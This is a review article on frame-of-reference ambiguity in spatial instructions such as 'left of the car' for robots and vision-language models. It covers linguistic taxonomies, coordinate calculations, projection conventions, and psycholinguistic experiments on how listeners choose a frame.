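# Frame of reference ambiguity in spatial instructions given to embodied AI

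## What "left of" can mean to a robot

Frame of reference ambiguity arises when a spatial phrase such as "left of", "in front of" or "behind" doesn't make clear whose left or whose front the speaker means. Linguists and psychologists have studied it for decades in conversation between people. It also matters in embodied AI, which deals with machines that act through a physical body, because a robot that misinterprets such a phrase drives to the wrong place or sets an object down in the wrong spot. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often leave the frame unstated and rely on context or cultural convention to supply it.

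Suppose a person and a robot face each other across a table, with a toy car between them whose bonnet points to the person's right. The person says, "Put the cup to the left of the car." Depending on whose left is meant, the cup could belong on any side of the car except the one nearest the person. If "left" means the person's left, the cup belongs behind the rear bumper. If it means the robot's left, the cup belongs in front of the bonnet, because the robot faces the opposite way. If it means the car's own left, as it would be for a driver looking forward, the cup belongs beside the car's door, on the side nearest the robot.

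These are the speaker-centred, robot-centred and object-centred readings of the instruction. The cup is the target object, the thing the speaker wants to locate or move, and the car is the reference object, the thing used to locate it. Levinson, in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996), calls the two "figure" and "ground", while Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *FoREST*, call them "locatum" and "relatum". The term "referent" can mislead because some authors use it for the target object and others for the reference object.

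A frame of reference is a set of axes that gives words like "left" and "behind" a direction in space. Shusterman and Li, in *A framework for work on frames of reference*, distinguish the thing that supplies the axes from the point where measurement along them starts. In the speaker-centred reading, the person's body supplies the axes, but measurement starts at the car.

### Two ways of sorting the frames

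An older scheme divides frames into deictic, intrinsic and extrinsic. *Why do speakers mix perspectives?* (Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring, 1999) summarizes the scheme as sorting frames by what anchors the description. A deictic frame is anchored by the speaker, an intrinsic one by an object with its own front and sides, and an extrinsic one by the surroundings, as in "north of the car". The scheme was already in use in early AI. *Various Views on Spatial Prepositions* (Retz-Schmidt, 1988) presented CITYTOUR, a dialogue system that could handle all three uses.

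Levinson instead classifies descriptions by their logical structure, meaning how many things they relate. An *intrinsic* description relates two things, the target object and the reference object, and takes its direction from a part of the reference object. English assigns such parts largely by function. The front of a television is the side people watch, and the front of a car is the side that normally leads when it moves. A *relative* description relates three things because it also needs a viewpoint distinct from both objects. "The ball is to the left of the tree" is neither true nor false until someone specifies where the viewer stands. An *absolute* description relates only the two objects, but takes its direction from fixed bearings.

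Absolute frames can be part of everyday speech, as Levinson's main case shows. Speakers of Tzeltal in the Mexican community of Tenejapa use "uphill" for roughly south and "downhill" for roughly north, even on flat ground, and would ask for the uphill one of two cups on a table. Their language has no phrase for "to the left of the tree". Levinson guesses that perhaps a third of human languages have fixed-bearing systems. The absolute frame matters less for English-speaking users of robots. Coventry, Andonova and colleagues (2018) note in *Cued by What We See and Hear* that it is infrequent in English at the scale of a tabletop, and when someone does use it, a phrase like "north of the car" refers to only one place.

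Relative, intrinsic and absolute descriptions respond differently to rotation. Suppose the cup is behind the car's rear bumper, which puts it to the left of the car from where the person sits. This relative description becomes false if the person walks round to the robot's side, but remains true if the person stays put and somebody spins the car on the spot. An intrinsic description, such as a cup by the car's left door being on the car's left, stays true wherever the person goes but becomes false once the car turns. An absolute description stays true after either change and becomes false only when somebody rotates the car and cup together.

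The two schemes classify "on my left" differently. In the older scheme it is deictic because the speaker is the anchor. For Levinson it is intrinsic because it relates only two things, the cup and the speaker's body, and the body has a left side just as a car does. Tversky and colleagues concede that this reasoning is sound. Speakers have inherent sides, so "the fountain is in front of me" has the same form as "the fountain is in front of City Hall", whereas "the fountain is left of City Hall" brings in a viewer as a third term. But they observe that in Levinson's scheme each frame no longer matches one type of anchor.

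Watson, Pickering and Branigan (2006), in *An Empirical Investigation into Spatial Reference Frame Taxonomy using Dialogue*, tested whether "in front of us" is an intrinsic description, as Levinson holds. People tend to reuse the frame a conversation partner has just used, so if Levinson is right, hearing the phrase should make them more likely to give intrinsic descriptions themselves. In the experiment, a confederate with a script described one picture, and a student then described another in which an intrinsic and a relative description would both be true. The phrase had no such effect among the 16 students, whose descriptions were intrinsic 34% of the time after an intrinsic description, 24% after "in front of us" and 23% after a relative one.

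That favours the older scheme, though a follow-up with 18 students weakens the case. In the first experiment, the reference object changed position on the screen after "in front of us" but not in the other conditions. When Watson and colleagues added an intrinsic description with the same change of position, the intrinsic share afterwards was 0.68, the same as after "in front of us". They call their support for the older scheme tentative, but even that seems too strong given these numbers.

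### The listener's viewpoint

The disagreement over how to classify "on my left" matters little for a robot, because the phrase picks out the same place under either label. How to classify the robot's own left matters more. Levinson classes "to the right of the lamp, from your point of view" as relative, along with the same phrase from the speaker's point of view, because both relate three things. That is consistent, but it puts opposite ends of the toy car in one category. The older scheme is no better. In the version Levinson criticises, only the speaker can anchor a deictic frame, so the listener's left is classed as intrinsic, along with the car's left. In the version Watson and colleagues describe, speaker and listener both count as deictic, so the two ends of the car are again in one category.

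Shusterman and Li object to this merging. They argue that a mug to the left of a computer from my viewpoint and a mug to its left from yours involve different frames, and that it is unclear whether the mind represents the two in the same way. Their own typology classifies frames by whether the axes come from the speaker, from another movable thing (including another person), or from the environment. Some linguists have also split Levinson's intrinsic class, treating phrases such as "in front of you" as a fourth, "direct" frame. Bohnemeyer et al., who compare the findings of eleven studies, group direct and relative frames together as egocentric.

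| What the person says and means | Older scheme | Levinson | Shusterman and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| "left of the car", the person's left | deictic | relative | egocentric |
| "left of the car", the robot's left | deictic or intrinsic, depending on the author | relative | non-egocentric, object-based |
| "left of the car", the car's left | intrinsic | intrinsic | non-egocentric, object-based |
| "on my left" | deictic | intrinsic | egocentric |
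| "north of the car" | extrinsic | absolute | environment-based |

No column distinguishes between the first three rows, but a robot has to do so to put the cup in the right place. Work on machines has therefore tended to add the listener explicitly. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes egocentric relative, addressee-centred relative and object-centred intrinsic frames, and illustrates them with a picture of a ball and a car. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from the viewpoint of a woman in the scene, and to its right relative to the car's own orientation. Premsri and Kordjamshidi likewise write that an embodied agent must understand the perspectives of the instruction's giver and follower at once, although their four classes include only one observer.

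### "Egocentric" and "allocentric"

Another pair of terms, "egocentric" and "allocentric", causes more confusion than either classification. Klatzky (1998) remarked in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations* that researchers in human spatial cognition and animal navigation often drew the distinction without defining it well. In psychology, "egocentric" usually refers to the body of the person under study. "Allocentric" covers everything else. Shusterman and Li find it applied to the port side of a ship, a bird's-eye view, the cardinal directions and sometimes another person's perspective. Researchers who study conversation need a narrower contrast, so they call a speaker "egocentric" for using their own viewpoint and "othercentric" for using their partner's.

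In papers on AI models, the "ego" in "egocentric" is normally the camera. In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a waiter in a bar. A guest's request for the wine "on your right" is egocentric, and a bartender's request for the beer "on my right" is allocentric. A psychologist studying the bartender would call the bartender's request egocentric. The paper also describes the allocentric system as a world-centred map independent of the observer's position, but a direction based on the bartender's body does not fit that description. Chen and colleagues use "allocentric" for relations to surrounding objects, such as a sofa that faces the observer. A plant to the left of the sofa in the image is on the sofa's own right.

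At the table, a paper on models may label the person's left "allocentric" while a paper on dialogue labels it "egocentric", and neither is wrong. A camera-centred reading takes directions from the image, and it matches the robot-centred reading only if the camera faces the same way as the robot. If the camera is mounted behind the person's shoulder, looking at the robot, the left of the image is the person's left. A robot that simply followed the image would then put the cup behind the rear bumper, as if it had taken the person's perspective.

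### The systems that receive the instruction

The research uses three kinds of model. One is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph of the table or give the cup's location, and an experimenter can ask it directly which side "left" refers to. To move anything, it needs other software to turn its answers into motion.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It may produce no words in response to the sentence about the cup, in which case the cup's final position is the only evidence of which frame it used.

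World-action models (WAMs) are a newer class of policy, the program that turns a robot's observations into actions. They build on world models. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a world model must predict how the robot's actions change the future, and generating plausible video is not enough. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines a WAM as a model that couples producing actions with predicting observations while the robot is running. The coupling can be explicit or hidden in the model's internal states. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) presents WAMs as an extension beyond VLAs because their predictions can help select the action. An explicit prediction might show the cup beside one end of the car before the arm moves, giving an observer a chance to object. But a WAM could predict the cup's arrival at any of the three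 spots equally well, so good prediction does not establish whose left the person meant.

### Choosing a frame and computing in it

To carry out the instruction, a robot must identify which frame the speaker meant (frame selection) and then compute directions in that frame (frame transformation). If it is told "to the left of the car, from the car's point of view", the instruction specifies the frame, but the robot must still recognise which way the car points and work out that the car's left side is the one nearer the robot. Selection draws on knowledge of people, who commonly switch frames within a conversation without saying so, according to *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026). Transformation is geometry and needs facts that the phrase does not contain. In Levinson's example, someone who remembers only that a bottle stood in front of a chair cannot determine whether it was to the chair's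 left or right in the relative sense without a record of where the viewer was.

A single misplaced cup may not show which mistake the robot made. If the person meant their own left and the cup lands in front of the bonnet, the robot may have chosen its own viewpoint, or it may have chosen the person's and failed to account for them sitting opposite. Telling these mistakes apart requires a test that names the frame in some questions but not in others. Lee and colleagues built such a test. They asked a model each question once with no perspective stated, and again from the camera's, the addressee's and the reference object's viewpoints. The question with no stated perspective shows which frame the model prefers, and the others show whether it can adopt a frame on request.

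Much of the evidence on machines covers only the second ability, transformation. Chen and colleagues complain that earlier datasets often require the question to specify its frame, or offer a fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues' method rebuilds the scene in three dimensions and re-expresses it in the axes of the reference object, which is purely transformation. Even a test with ambiguous sentences may not penalise selecting the wrong frame. Premsri and Kordjamshidi accept any answer that is valid under some reading, and report separately which reading each model tends to use. Chen and colleagues train their own model to describe a scene in both frames, which is sensible when someone asks where the plant is, but a robot placing a cup has to choose one location.

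The two problems also need different solutions. To select a frame of reference, the robot can ask the speaker a clarification question before acting, and a reply as short as "My left" can settle it. The robot must still work out where the speaker's left is.

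## How each reading is computed, and when the readings disagree

Once the scene has coordinates, someone's left is simple to calculate. Seen from above, the toy car is on the table at (0, 0), with its bonnet pointing along (1, 0). The person sits at (0, −1), facing (0, 1), and the robot stands at (0, 1), facing (0, −1). For anything facing (a, b), left is the direction (−b, a), a quarter turn anticlockwise, and right is (b, −a).

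The person's left is therefore (−1, 0), the robot's is (1, 0) and the car's is (0, 1), so the cup could belong in any of these three places.

In the car's own frame, "behind the car" is opposite to the way the car faces, at (−1, 0). But an English speaker looking at the car normally uses "behind" for its far side, which lies in the direction the speaker is facing. That direction is (0, 1) for the person and (0, −1) for the robot.

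| Phrase | Speaker-centred | Robot-centred | Object-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of the car | (−1, 0), rear bumper | (1, 0), bonnet | (0, 1), robot's side |
| right of the car | (1, 0), bonnet | (−1, 0), rear bumper | (0, −1), person's side |
| in front of the car | (0, −1), person's side | (0, 1), robot's side | (1, 0), bonnet |
| behind the car | (0, 1), robot's side | (0, −1), person's side | (−1, 0), rear bumper |

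Every phrase could refer to any of three places. The speaker-centred and robot-centred places are always on opposite sides of the car because the speaker and the robot face each other.

The calculation depends on which way the viewer faces, which isn't always obvious. Levinson notes that a language may take this from the viewer's body or from their gaze. *Commonsense Spatial Reasoning for Visually Intelligent Agents* (Chiatti, Bardaro and colleagues, 2021) uses the line of sight for a mobile robot. It turns the robot's axes until the forward one points at the reference object, then moves the axes onto that object. A robot driving past the car would therefore compute "left" as if it were looking straight at the car.

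The line-of-sight rule can make the robot put the cup on the wrong side of an object if the person has their back to it. Suppose a ball replaces the car and the person turns round to face (0, −1). The rule gives (−1, 0) as their left of the ball, which is what they would say if they imagined turning back to look. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, tested whether people imagine this turn by having speakers of four languages describe drawings of an observer, seen from above, from the observer's viewpoint. The most common pattern in every language kept the observer's unturned left, here (1, 0). For reference objects without a front, this pattern made up 87% of American English speakers' answers on the drawings that could reveal it.

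### Giving a ball a front

A ball has no front or sides of its own, so the viewer has to assign them. A projection is the rule that maps the viewer's axes onto the reference object. The *translated* projection, used in Hausa, keeps the axes pointing the same way. The ball's front then points the way the viewer is facing, and "in front of the ball" means on its far side. The *rotated* projection, used in Tamil, turns the axes 180 degrees, which swaps front with back and left with right. The *reflected* projection, usual in English, swaps only front and back.

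| The person says | Reflected | Translated | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of the ball | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| right of the ball | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| in front of the ball | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| behind the ball | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

A cup at (1, −1), near the person and off to their right, gets a different description under each projection. For a similar layout of a ball and a box, *How Relative is the Relative Frame of Reference?* by Beller and Bender gives "in front and to the right" for reflection, "behind and to the right" for translation, and "in front and to the left" for rotation. The projection also applies to the car when someone describes it from a viewer's position. The speaker-centred and robot-centred columns of the first table assume reflection, which is the usual choice in English, although Beller and colleagues found that a minority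 of American English speakers used translation.

Reflection seems odd because it turns the object to face the viewer without exchanging its left and right. Your reflection in a mirror likewise faces you, but the hand on your left still appears on your left. Levinson compares this to a viewer writing their axes on a transparent sheet, flipping it over and laying it on the object. The edge marked "front" is now nearest the viewer, while the edges marked "left" and "right" stay where they were.

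A program can confuse left and right when it uses mirror-image axes. Suppose it gives the ball a front facing the person, at (0, −1), and then finds the ball's left with the formula (−b, a). The result, (1, 0), is correct for the rotated projection but wrong for the reflected one used in English. The formula works for bodies, whose front, right, back and left run clockwise when seen from above. Reflected axes run anticlockwise, so the program must take left directly from the viewer. Chiatti and colleagues' rules do this by keeping the robot's own left and right. They use "in front of" for the near side of the object and "behind" for the far side.

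Levinson doubts that English speakers flip their axes. They may never transfer left and right to the object, and instead judge them by horizontal direction in their field of view. "Behind" could then mean that the target's base appears higher in view than the reference object, or that the reference object partly hides the target. At the table, both accounts give the same answers. The answers can differ if someone holds the cup in the air on the near side of the ball, where its base may appear higher even though the cup is closer.

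The rotated projection uses the axes of an imaginary person facing the speaker, as Shusterman and Li explain, and at this table the robot stands where that person would be. When someone using this projection says "left of the ball", they therefore mean the robot's own left, even though they are speaking from their own viewpoint.

### How far "left" extends

People accept "left" for positions across an area, which psychologists call the region of acceptability, not just along a line. On the usual account, people judge a phrase by centring a map of good and bad positions, called a spatial template, on the reference object and aligning it with their chosen frame.

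Lee and colleagues define two simple templates, a hemisphere rule and a cosine rule, and score models against both. Both rules use the deviation angle θ, the angle between the exact direction of the phrase and the line from the reference object to the target object. The hemisphere rule gives a score of 1 to any position less than 90° from the exact direction and 0 to all others. The cosine rule gives (cos θ + 1)/2, which falls smoothly from 1 in the exact direction to 0 in the opposite one. At 45° the hemisphere rule gives 1 and the cosine rule gives 0.85. At 90° the hemisphere rule gives 0 and the cosine rule gives 0.5.

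Human judgements fit neither rule. *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language* (Vanooteghem and Schaeken) reviews studies in which people's ratings fell as the angle grew, whereas the hemisphere rule gives 1° and 89° the same score. When experimenters arranged objects in a grid, positions exactly on the axis also got higher ratings than the trend at other angles would predict. The cosine rule has no such peak, since a cup 10° off the axis still scores 0.99. It also gives too high a score at 90°, where a cup straight behind the car gets 0.5 for being to its left. People's ratings drop further when another object is nearby, which neither rule takes into account. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the real regions vary between people and situations.

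Vanooteghem and Schaeken explain the peak by the other phrases the speaker could have used. For a cup exactly to the left, "to the left" is the only direction phrase that fits. A cup on the diagonal could be called "behind and to the left", so "to the left" alone is a poor choice for it. Their model combines this competition between phrases with a bell-curve template whose width varies from person to person. The results of their experiment largely matched the model's predictions, though only 20 people took part in the main test.

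This gives a robot good reason to put the cup on the axis. It should probably also keep the cup close to the car, because people who guessed an object's location from a description tended to choose positions near the reference object and in line with it.

Software may use a much narrower region. Chiatti and colleagues enclose the reference object in a box, turn the box to line up with the robot's view, and extend a strip outwards from each side. The target object counts as to the left if any part of it overlaps the left strip. Since the strip is no wider than the box, a small cup far out on the diagonal can be neither to the left of the car nor behind it, whereas the hemisphere rule would make it both.

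People apply each direction term to a broad region, so one position can be acceptable under two readings. A cup at (−1, 1) is 45° from the person's left and 45° from the car's own left, so the cosine rule gives it 0.85 on both. The person's left and the robot's left are opposite directions, so their cosine scores always add up to 1 and no position can score above 0.5 on both. Even where a diagonal position scores well on two readings, it is a doubtful compromise, because a speaker who wanted the cup there would probably have mentioned both directions.

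### When the readings lead to different places

Frame ambiguity matters only when the wording and the scene allow readings that refer to different objects or places. Sometimes the wording allows only one reading. Levinson contrasts "to the left of the chair", which is ambiguous, with "at the chair's left", which means the chair's own left side.

The scene can also resolve the ambiguity, particularly when the robot has to find an object. Suppose the person says, "Pick up the cup to the left of the car." If the only cup is behind the rear bumper, the robot can pick it up without deciding whose left was meant. If there is a second cup in front of the bonnet, the person's left and the robot's left refer to different cups. Placing a cup is harder because an empty spot isn't evidence against a reading. The scene helps only if one of the spots is blocked or lies beyond the edge of the table.

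Replacing the car with a ball removes the object-centred reading, but the instruction is still ambiguous because the person's left of the ball is still (−1, 0) and the robot's is still (1, 0).

When a chair is seen from behind, some direction words are ambiguous but others are not. If the chair takes the car's place and faces away from the person along (0, 1), its left is (−1, 0), the same as the person's, so "left of the chair" is ambiguous only if the speaker might also mean the robot's viewpoint. "In front of the chair" means (0, 1) by the chair's own front but (0, −1) from the person's viewpoint. The robot sees the chair's front, so the reading from its viewpoint matches the chair's for "in front of" but not for "left".

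Turning the chair to face the person reverses the pattern, so the person-based and chair-based readings agree on front and back but not on left and right. If the chair stands sideways, like the car, the readings disagree on all four words. No orientation makes them agree on all four, because the person's reflected axes are a mirror image and the chair's are not. With the translated projection, they would agree on all four whenever the chair faced away from the person.

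If the robot moves to stand beside the person, both face (0, 1), and the speaker-centred and robot-centred readings coincide. "Left of the ball" then means (−1, 0) for both, so the robot doesn't need to ask. "Left of the car" remains ambiguous because the car's own left is still (0, 1). "In front of the ball" is also ambiguous if the person might be using translation, because translation and reflection give opposite fronts for the same arrangement (Bender et al., 2020).

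The side-by-side case also matters for experiments, because a correct answer there doesn't show whose viewpoint someone used. In Beller and colleagues' drawings of objects ahead of the observer, the observer always faced the same way as the participant, so either viewpoint gave the same answer. Beller and colleagues had to use the drawings of objects behind the observer to check that participants had taken the observer's perspective.

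A robot often stands somewhere between side by side and face to face with the other viewer, and the two readings disagree more as the angle between their viewing directions grows. If they look at the ball from directions at right angles, a position midway between their lefts scores 0.85 on both readings under the cosine rule. If they face each other, the midway position scores 0.5 on both.

### Other gaps in an instruction

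An instruction can be unclear for reasons unrelated to the frame of reference. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts ambiguous instructions into four types. An instruction may fit several objects of the same kind, use a loose adjective such as "large", use a spatial term that depends on the viewer, or contain a verb with conflicting interpretations. The paper's dataset has 11,601 ambiguous instructions for real indoor scenes, of which 15% are spatial and 46% involve several objects of the same kind. These shares are weak evidence of how often each type occurs in speech, because the researchers had a language model generate examples of each type. Their definition of spatial ambiguity also mentions only the viewpoints of the user and the agent, which leaves out directions set by an object itself, such as a car's own left.

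A simple test for frame ambiguity is whether naming the viewpoint would resolve it. Suppose there are two cups on the table and the person says, "Put the cup to the left of the car, my left." The robot knows where to put the cup but not which one to pick up. If the person instead says "the red cup" and leaves out "my left", the robot knows which cup to move but not where to put it.

Distance is vague rather than ambiguous. Roth and Franconeri observe that a stapler is to the left of a keyboard whether it is two inches away or two feet, and "my left" doesn't specify the distance either. The robot can usually pick a sensible distance, since a cup 12 centimetres from the car will do about as well as one at 10, but a wrong guess about the frame can put the cup at the opposite end of the car. Ding and colleagues also exclude acceptable vagueness, counting an instruction as ambiguous only if the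 robot would have to guess dangerously or ask. For "near", Chiatti and colleagues set a threshold and treat two objects as near each other when the gap between them is below it.

Naming the viewpoint doesn't clarify an ambiguous verb. Ding and colleagues give the example "deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. If the person says, "Deal with the cup on my left," the robot can find the correct cup and still throw it away when the person wanted to keep it.

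## How a listener settles on a frame

A listener who hears "left of the car" has to settle on one reading before acting. Most experiments on how people do this involve one person, a picture and a sentence, and usually test the word "above" instead of "left". For "above", gravity, the viewer's body and the object's own top normally give the same direction. An experimenter can separate them by tipping the object over or having the viewer lie down.

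### Gravity, the viewer and the object

In *Preferences among reference systems in the use of the spatial term above* (Carlson, 1991), 288 students rated sentences such as "The fly is above the cat" from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 5 (perfectly acceptable). Some pictures showed the object upright, and others showed it turned 90 degrees for a plausible reason, such as a car hanging nose down from a crane.

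When the object was upright, "above" got an average rating of 4.86 for a fly over it and 1.60 for a fly beside it, which isn't above it in any frame. When the object was tipped, "above" got 4.51 for a fly above it by gravity, but only 1.76 for a fly next to the object's own top.

Garnham proposed in 1989 that people cannot use "above" in a way that conflicts with gravity. If so, students should rate "above" no higher for a fly at the tipped object's own top than for a fly in a clearly wrong place. They rated it 0.15 higher, a difference that was statistically significant across students but not across pictures. This suggests that the object's own top has very little effect on how people judge "above".

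Carlson, by then publishing as Carlson-Radvansky, and thesis supervisor David Irwin reported four experiments on the question in *Frames of Reference in Vision and Language* (1993). In one, people placed the fly themselves to match a sentence about a tipped object. They put it above the object relative to gravity 83.8% of the time and at the object's own top 8.8% of the time. The other 7.5% fitted both readings. People found the object-centred reading more acceptable when the fly was closer, when the picture contained another reference object, and when all the sentences were object-centred.

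These viewers were upright, so "above" by gravity was also "above" by their own bodies. In the fourth experiment, people lay on their sides, so gravity, their own bodies and the tipped object each gave a different direction for "above". Fewer than 1% of their descriptions based "above" on the direction of their own heads. The participants may have imagined themselves upright, in which case the experiment understates how much people rely on their own bodies.

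Without gravity, people fall back on their bodies to decide which way is up. Friederici and Levelt (1990), in *Spatial reference in weightlessness*, tested two astronauts, who could still describe where things were during a space flight. They mostly used their own head-to-foot direction, even when pictures of trees suggested a different direction for "up".

The preference for gravity doesn't apply to "left", because gravity doesn't define a horizontal direction. The participant was also the only viewer in these experiments, so the results can show whether people prefer a viewer's frame to an object's, but not whether a listener would choose the speaker's left or their own.

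### Several frames at once

Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin (1994), in *Reference Frame Activation during Spatial Term Assignment*, asked how people settle on one of several possible frames. Under the single frame hypothesis, people take the direction of "above" from one source, such as gravity, and ignore the others. Under the multiple frame hypothesis, people derive a direction from every available source and must then choose between them. Response times can distinguish the two hypotheses. If people use only gravity, the direction of the object's top should not affect how quickly they judge whether a fly is above the object. If they use several frames, they should respond more slowly when the frames disagree.

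Participants read a sentence such as "The fly is above the table", saw a picture, and answered as quickly as possible whether the sentence was correct. Schultheis (2007), in *A Computational Model of Control Mechanisms in Spatial Term Use*, lists the average times. These are for participants who sat upright:

| Object | Position of the fly | Answer | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright | above in every frame | yes | 642 |
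| tipped | above by gravity and the viewer's body | yes | 815 |
| tipped | at the object's own top | yes | 1,019 |
| tipped | at the object's own top | no | 893 |
| tipped | at the object's own bottom | no | 834 |

People were fastest when every frame agreed. When the object was tipped, they took 173 milliseconds longer to accept a fly that was above it by gravity. That fits the multiple frame hypothesis, but the delay could also arise because people take longer to recognise a tipped object. The two "no" rows avoid this problem because the object is tipped in both. Participants took 59 milliseconds longer to reject the sentence when the fly was at the object's own top than when it was at the bottom. The object's frame apparently affected people even though they answered by gravity.

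Carlson-Radvansky and Irwin conclude that several frames become active and compete. A frame is "active" if it has already given the word a direction, whether or not the person ends up using it. In another experiment, they told participants about all three frames and asked them to be ready for any of them, and performance got worse.

Schultheis modelled the competition with four units, one each for up, down, left and right in the picture. Gravity, the viewer's body and the object add 7.2, 0.7 and 2.1 respectively to the activity of the unit for the direction they indicate, based on how often participants in the 1994 study had used each frame. At each step, every unit reinforces itself and inhibits the others, until one is more than 27.6 times as active as the rest combined. For an upright viewer and a tipped object, gravity and the viewer's body together give one direction 7.9 against 2.1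 for the object's, and the model takes 60 steps to settle on gravity's direction, compared with none when all the sources agree. The step counts correlated with the human response times at 0.71, although the model doesn't explain why people were slower to answer "no" or when lying down.

The units in this model represent directions, so frames compete only when they give different directions. If a chair faced away from the person, its left would match the person's left, and the two frames would not compete.

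Once people choose a frame, they seem to suppress the one they rejected. Carlson-Radvansky and Jiang (1998), in *Inhibition Accompanies Reference-Frame Selection*, tested this with pairs of pictures. In the first picture, a dot was above a tipped object by gravity, so participants had to disregard the object's own top. In the second, the correct answer depended on the object's own axis. Participants responded to the second picture more slowly than they did when the first had shown an object with no top, such as a ball. The delay affected both ends of the axis, so disregarding an object's "above" also made its "below" harder to use.

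Something other than suppression may cause the delay. *Negative priming from ignored distractors in visual selection* (Fox, 1995) reviews similar delays in attention experiments and gives two other explanations. The later display's features may not match those of the earlier one, or the later display may remind people of the earlier one, where they had to respond differently. Under all three explanations, a listener who has just disregarded the car's own front should be slower to use it in the next sentence.

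People also differ in how completely they commit to a frame. Carlson-Radvansky and Logan (1997) had participants rate how well "above" described many positions around a tipped object. Some participants favoured one frame and others accepted both, and positions acceptable in both frames got higher ratings than positions acceptable in only one. In a timed version, participants told to use a single frame still took longer and made more mistakes when they had to reject a position that fitted the other frame.

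### The target object's orientation

Burigo and Coventry (2004) found in *Spatial Language and Reference Frame Assignment* that turning the target object affects how people judge "above", even though the word's direction depends by definition on the reference object, the viewer or the surroundings. In their third experiment, 23 students rated, from 1 to 9, sentences about target objects with a clear top and bottom. For "above", ratings averaged about 6.3 when the target was upright and about 5.5 when it was upside down. The effect appeared whether or not the reference object had a top of its own.

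Burigo and Coventry infer that people activate a frame for the target object as well. A simpler explanation is that people give lower ratings to pictures of upside-down things. A target that pointed at the reference object from above was roughly upside down, and ratings for "above" averaged 5.6. A target that pointed at the reference object from below was roughly upright, and ratings for "below" averaged 5.8, close to the 6.0 for fully upright targets. Both explanations fit these figures. The experiments tested only "above", "below", "over" and "under", so it remains unclear whether turning a toy figure would change where people accept it as "left of the car".

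### Cues that shift the choice

People give more object-centred descriptions, and fewer viewer-based ones, when the reference object has a front.

Even then, the purpose of the instruction can change how people interpret it. Carlson describes an experiment by Cox and Isard (1990) in which two groups of children, averaging nearly six and nearly ten years old, placed a doll beside a toy car that faced away from them. When told simply to put the doll in front of the car, they tended to put it by the bonnet. When asked to place it so that they could pretend to photograph the doll and the car, they put it on the side nearest them. When the instruction mentioned both the photograph and "in front of the car", their choices were split between the two places. Adding the photograph to the same phrase drew attention to the child's viewpoint.

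The way two objects are used together also affects which frame people choose. Coventry and colleagues describe a picture of a mail carrier to the left of a mailbox. When the mail carrier faced the mailbox, people preferred the object-centred "in front of". When the mail carrier faced away, they preferred "to the left of", from their own viewpoint. Function can also change how well a word fits within a frame. In another experiment that Burigo and Coventry summarise, people rated an umbrella as more "over" a person when it kept the rain off than when the rain hit the person. Function influenced "over" and "under" more than "above" and "below". A cup and a toy car have no obvious joint use, so this cue wouldn't help much at the table.

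Movement can draw attention to one frame. Coventry and colleagues tested this on German speakers by having an experimenter sit beside each participant and turn a picture as if unsure which way round it should go. The experimenter turned either the reference object alone or the whole scene. On the next description, 71% of participants used the object-centred frame after seeing the object turn, compared with 51% after seeing the whole scene turn. Among those who had not also heard an example sentence using either frame, 19 of 22 used the object-centred frame after the object turned and 5 of 16 after the whole scene turned. Example sentences had a larger effect overall, with 86% using the object-centred frame after an object-centred example and 27% after a viewer-based one.

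The experiment gives a listener some reason to think that a speaker who has just turned the car round is referring to the car's own sides. But it measured how people speak, so it doesn't show that a listener who saw the car turn would interpret "left" differently.

Movement can also change which projection a listener uses. Beller and colleagues note that English-speaking adults often switch from reflection to translation when something is moving, so "in front" means further along in the direction of travel.

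### Why left and right are harder

People are slower with left and right than with other directions, even when only their own body is involved. When Franklin and Tversky had participants imagine standing in a scene and say where objects were, participants were quickest for objects above or below them, slower for front and back, and slowest for left and right. The usual explanation is that gravity and the difference between head and feet mark the vertical axis, and the eyes and the direction of walking mark the front, but the body's two sides look much the same.

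A listener can often see which end of a car is the front, but usually has to use the front and top to work out which side is its left. The rule depends on the object. People assign a chair's left and right as if they were sitting in it, but a desk's as if they were facing it. If a chair and a desk both face the same person, the chair's right side is on the person's left, and the desk's right side is on the person's right.

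Some readings of "left" may compete less strongly than others. Carlson and Van Deman repeated the suppression experiments with all three axes. After participants disregarded the object's frame, they found its front-back axis harder to use, but not its left-right axis. They also found an object's own left and right very difficult to use. Carlson and Van Deman suggest that people don't normally activate an object's left and right, so there is nothing to suppress.

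If they are correct, a listener should think of the car's own left less readily on hearing "left of the car" than of its bonnet on hearing "in front of the car". Wunderlich (1981) reported a preference for object-centred descriptions with "in front of" and "behind" when the reference object had a front, which fits this idea. But the idea only makes the car's own left a less likely reading, and doesn't help a robot choose between the person's left and its own.

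### Differences between languages and between speakers

The frame a listener should expect depends on the speaker's language. Unlike Tzeltal speakers, speakers of European languages tend to reserve fixed bearings for large spaces and use object-centred or viewer-based descriptions for small ones. According to Beller and colleagues, English speakers appear to prefer the object-centred frame when the reference object has a front, whereas German speakers prefer it only in some contexts.

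Beller and colleagues compared 137 speakers of German, 137 of American English, 70 of Mandarin and 116 of Tongan, most of them students. Each participant saw 12 drawings of an observer and two objects, and chose one of eight descriptions from the observer's viewpoint, such as "in front of" or "behind and to the left of". The objects were in front of the observer for about half the participants and behind the observer for the rest. In half the drawings, the reference object had a front.

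One answer often fits several frames. If someone says a circle is "in front of" an arrow pointing at them, they could be using the arrow's own front, the reflected projection or the rotated one. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate each group's strategies from the whole set of answers.

In the four groups Beller and colleagues studied, people used translation as often as reflection for objects in front of them, although many researchers had treated reflection as the natural choice. Preferences differed substantially within each language as well as between languages. Harris and Strommen had earlier found translation in about 25% of English-speaking children, even for stationary objects. Beller and colleagues deliberately left out a conversation partner, so their results describe people's habits, not how they would adjust to someone sitting opposite.

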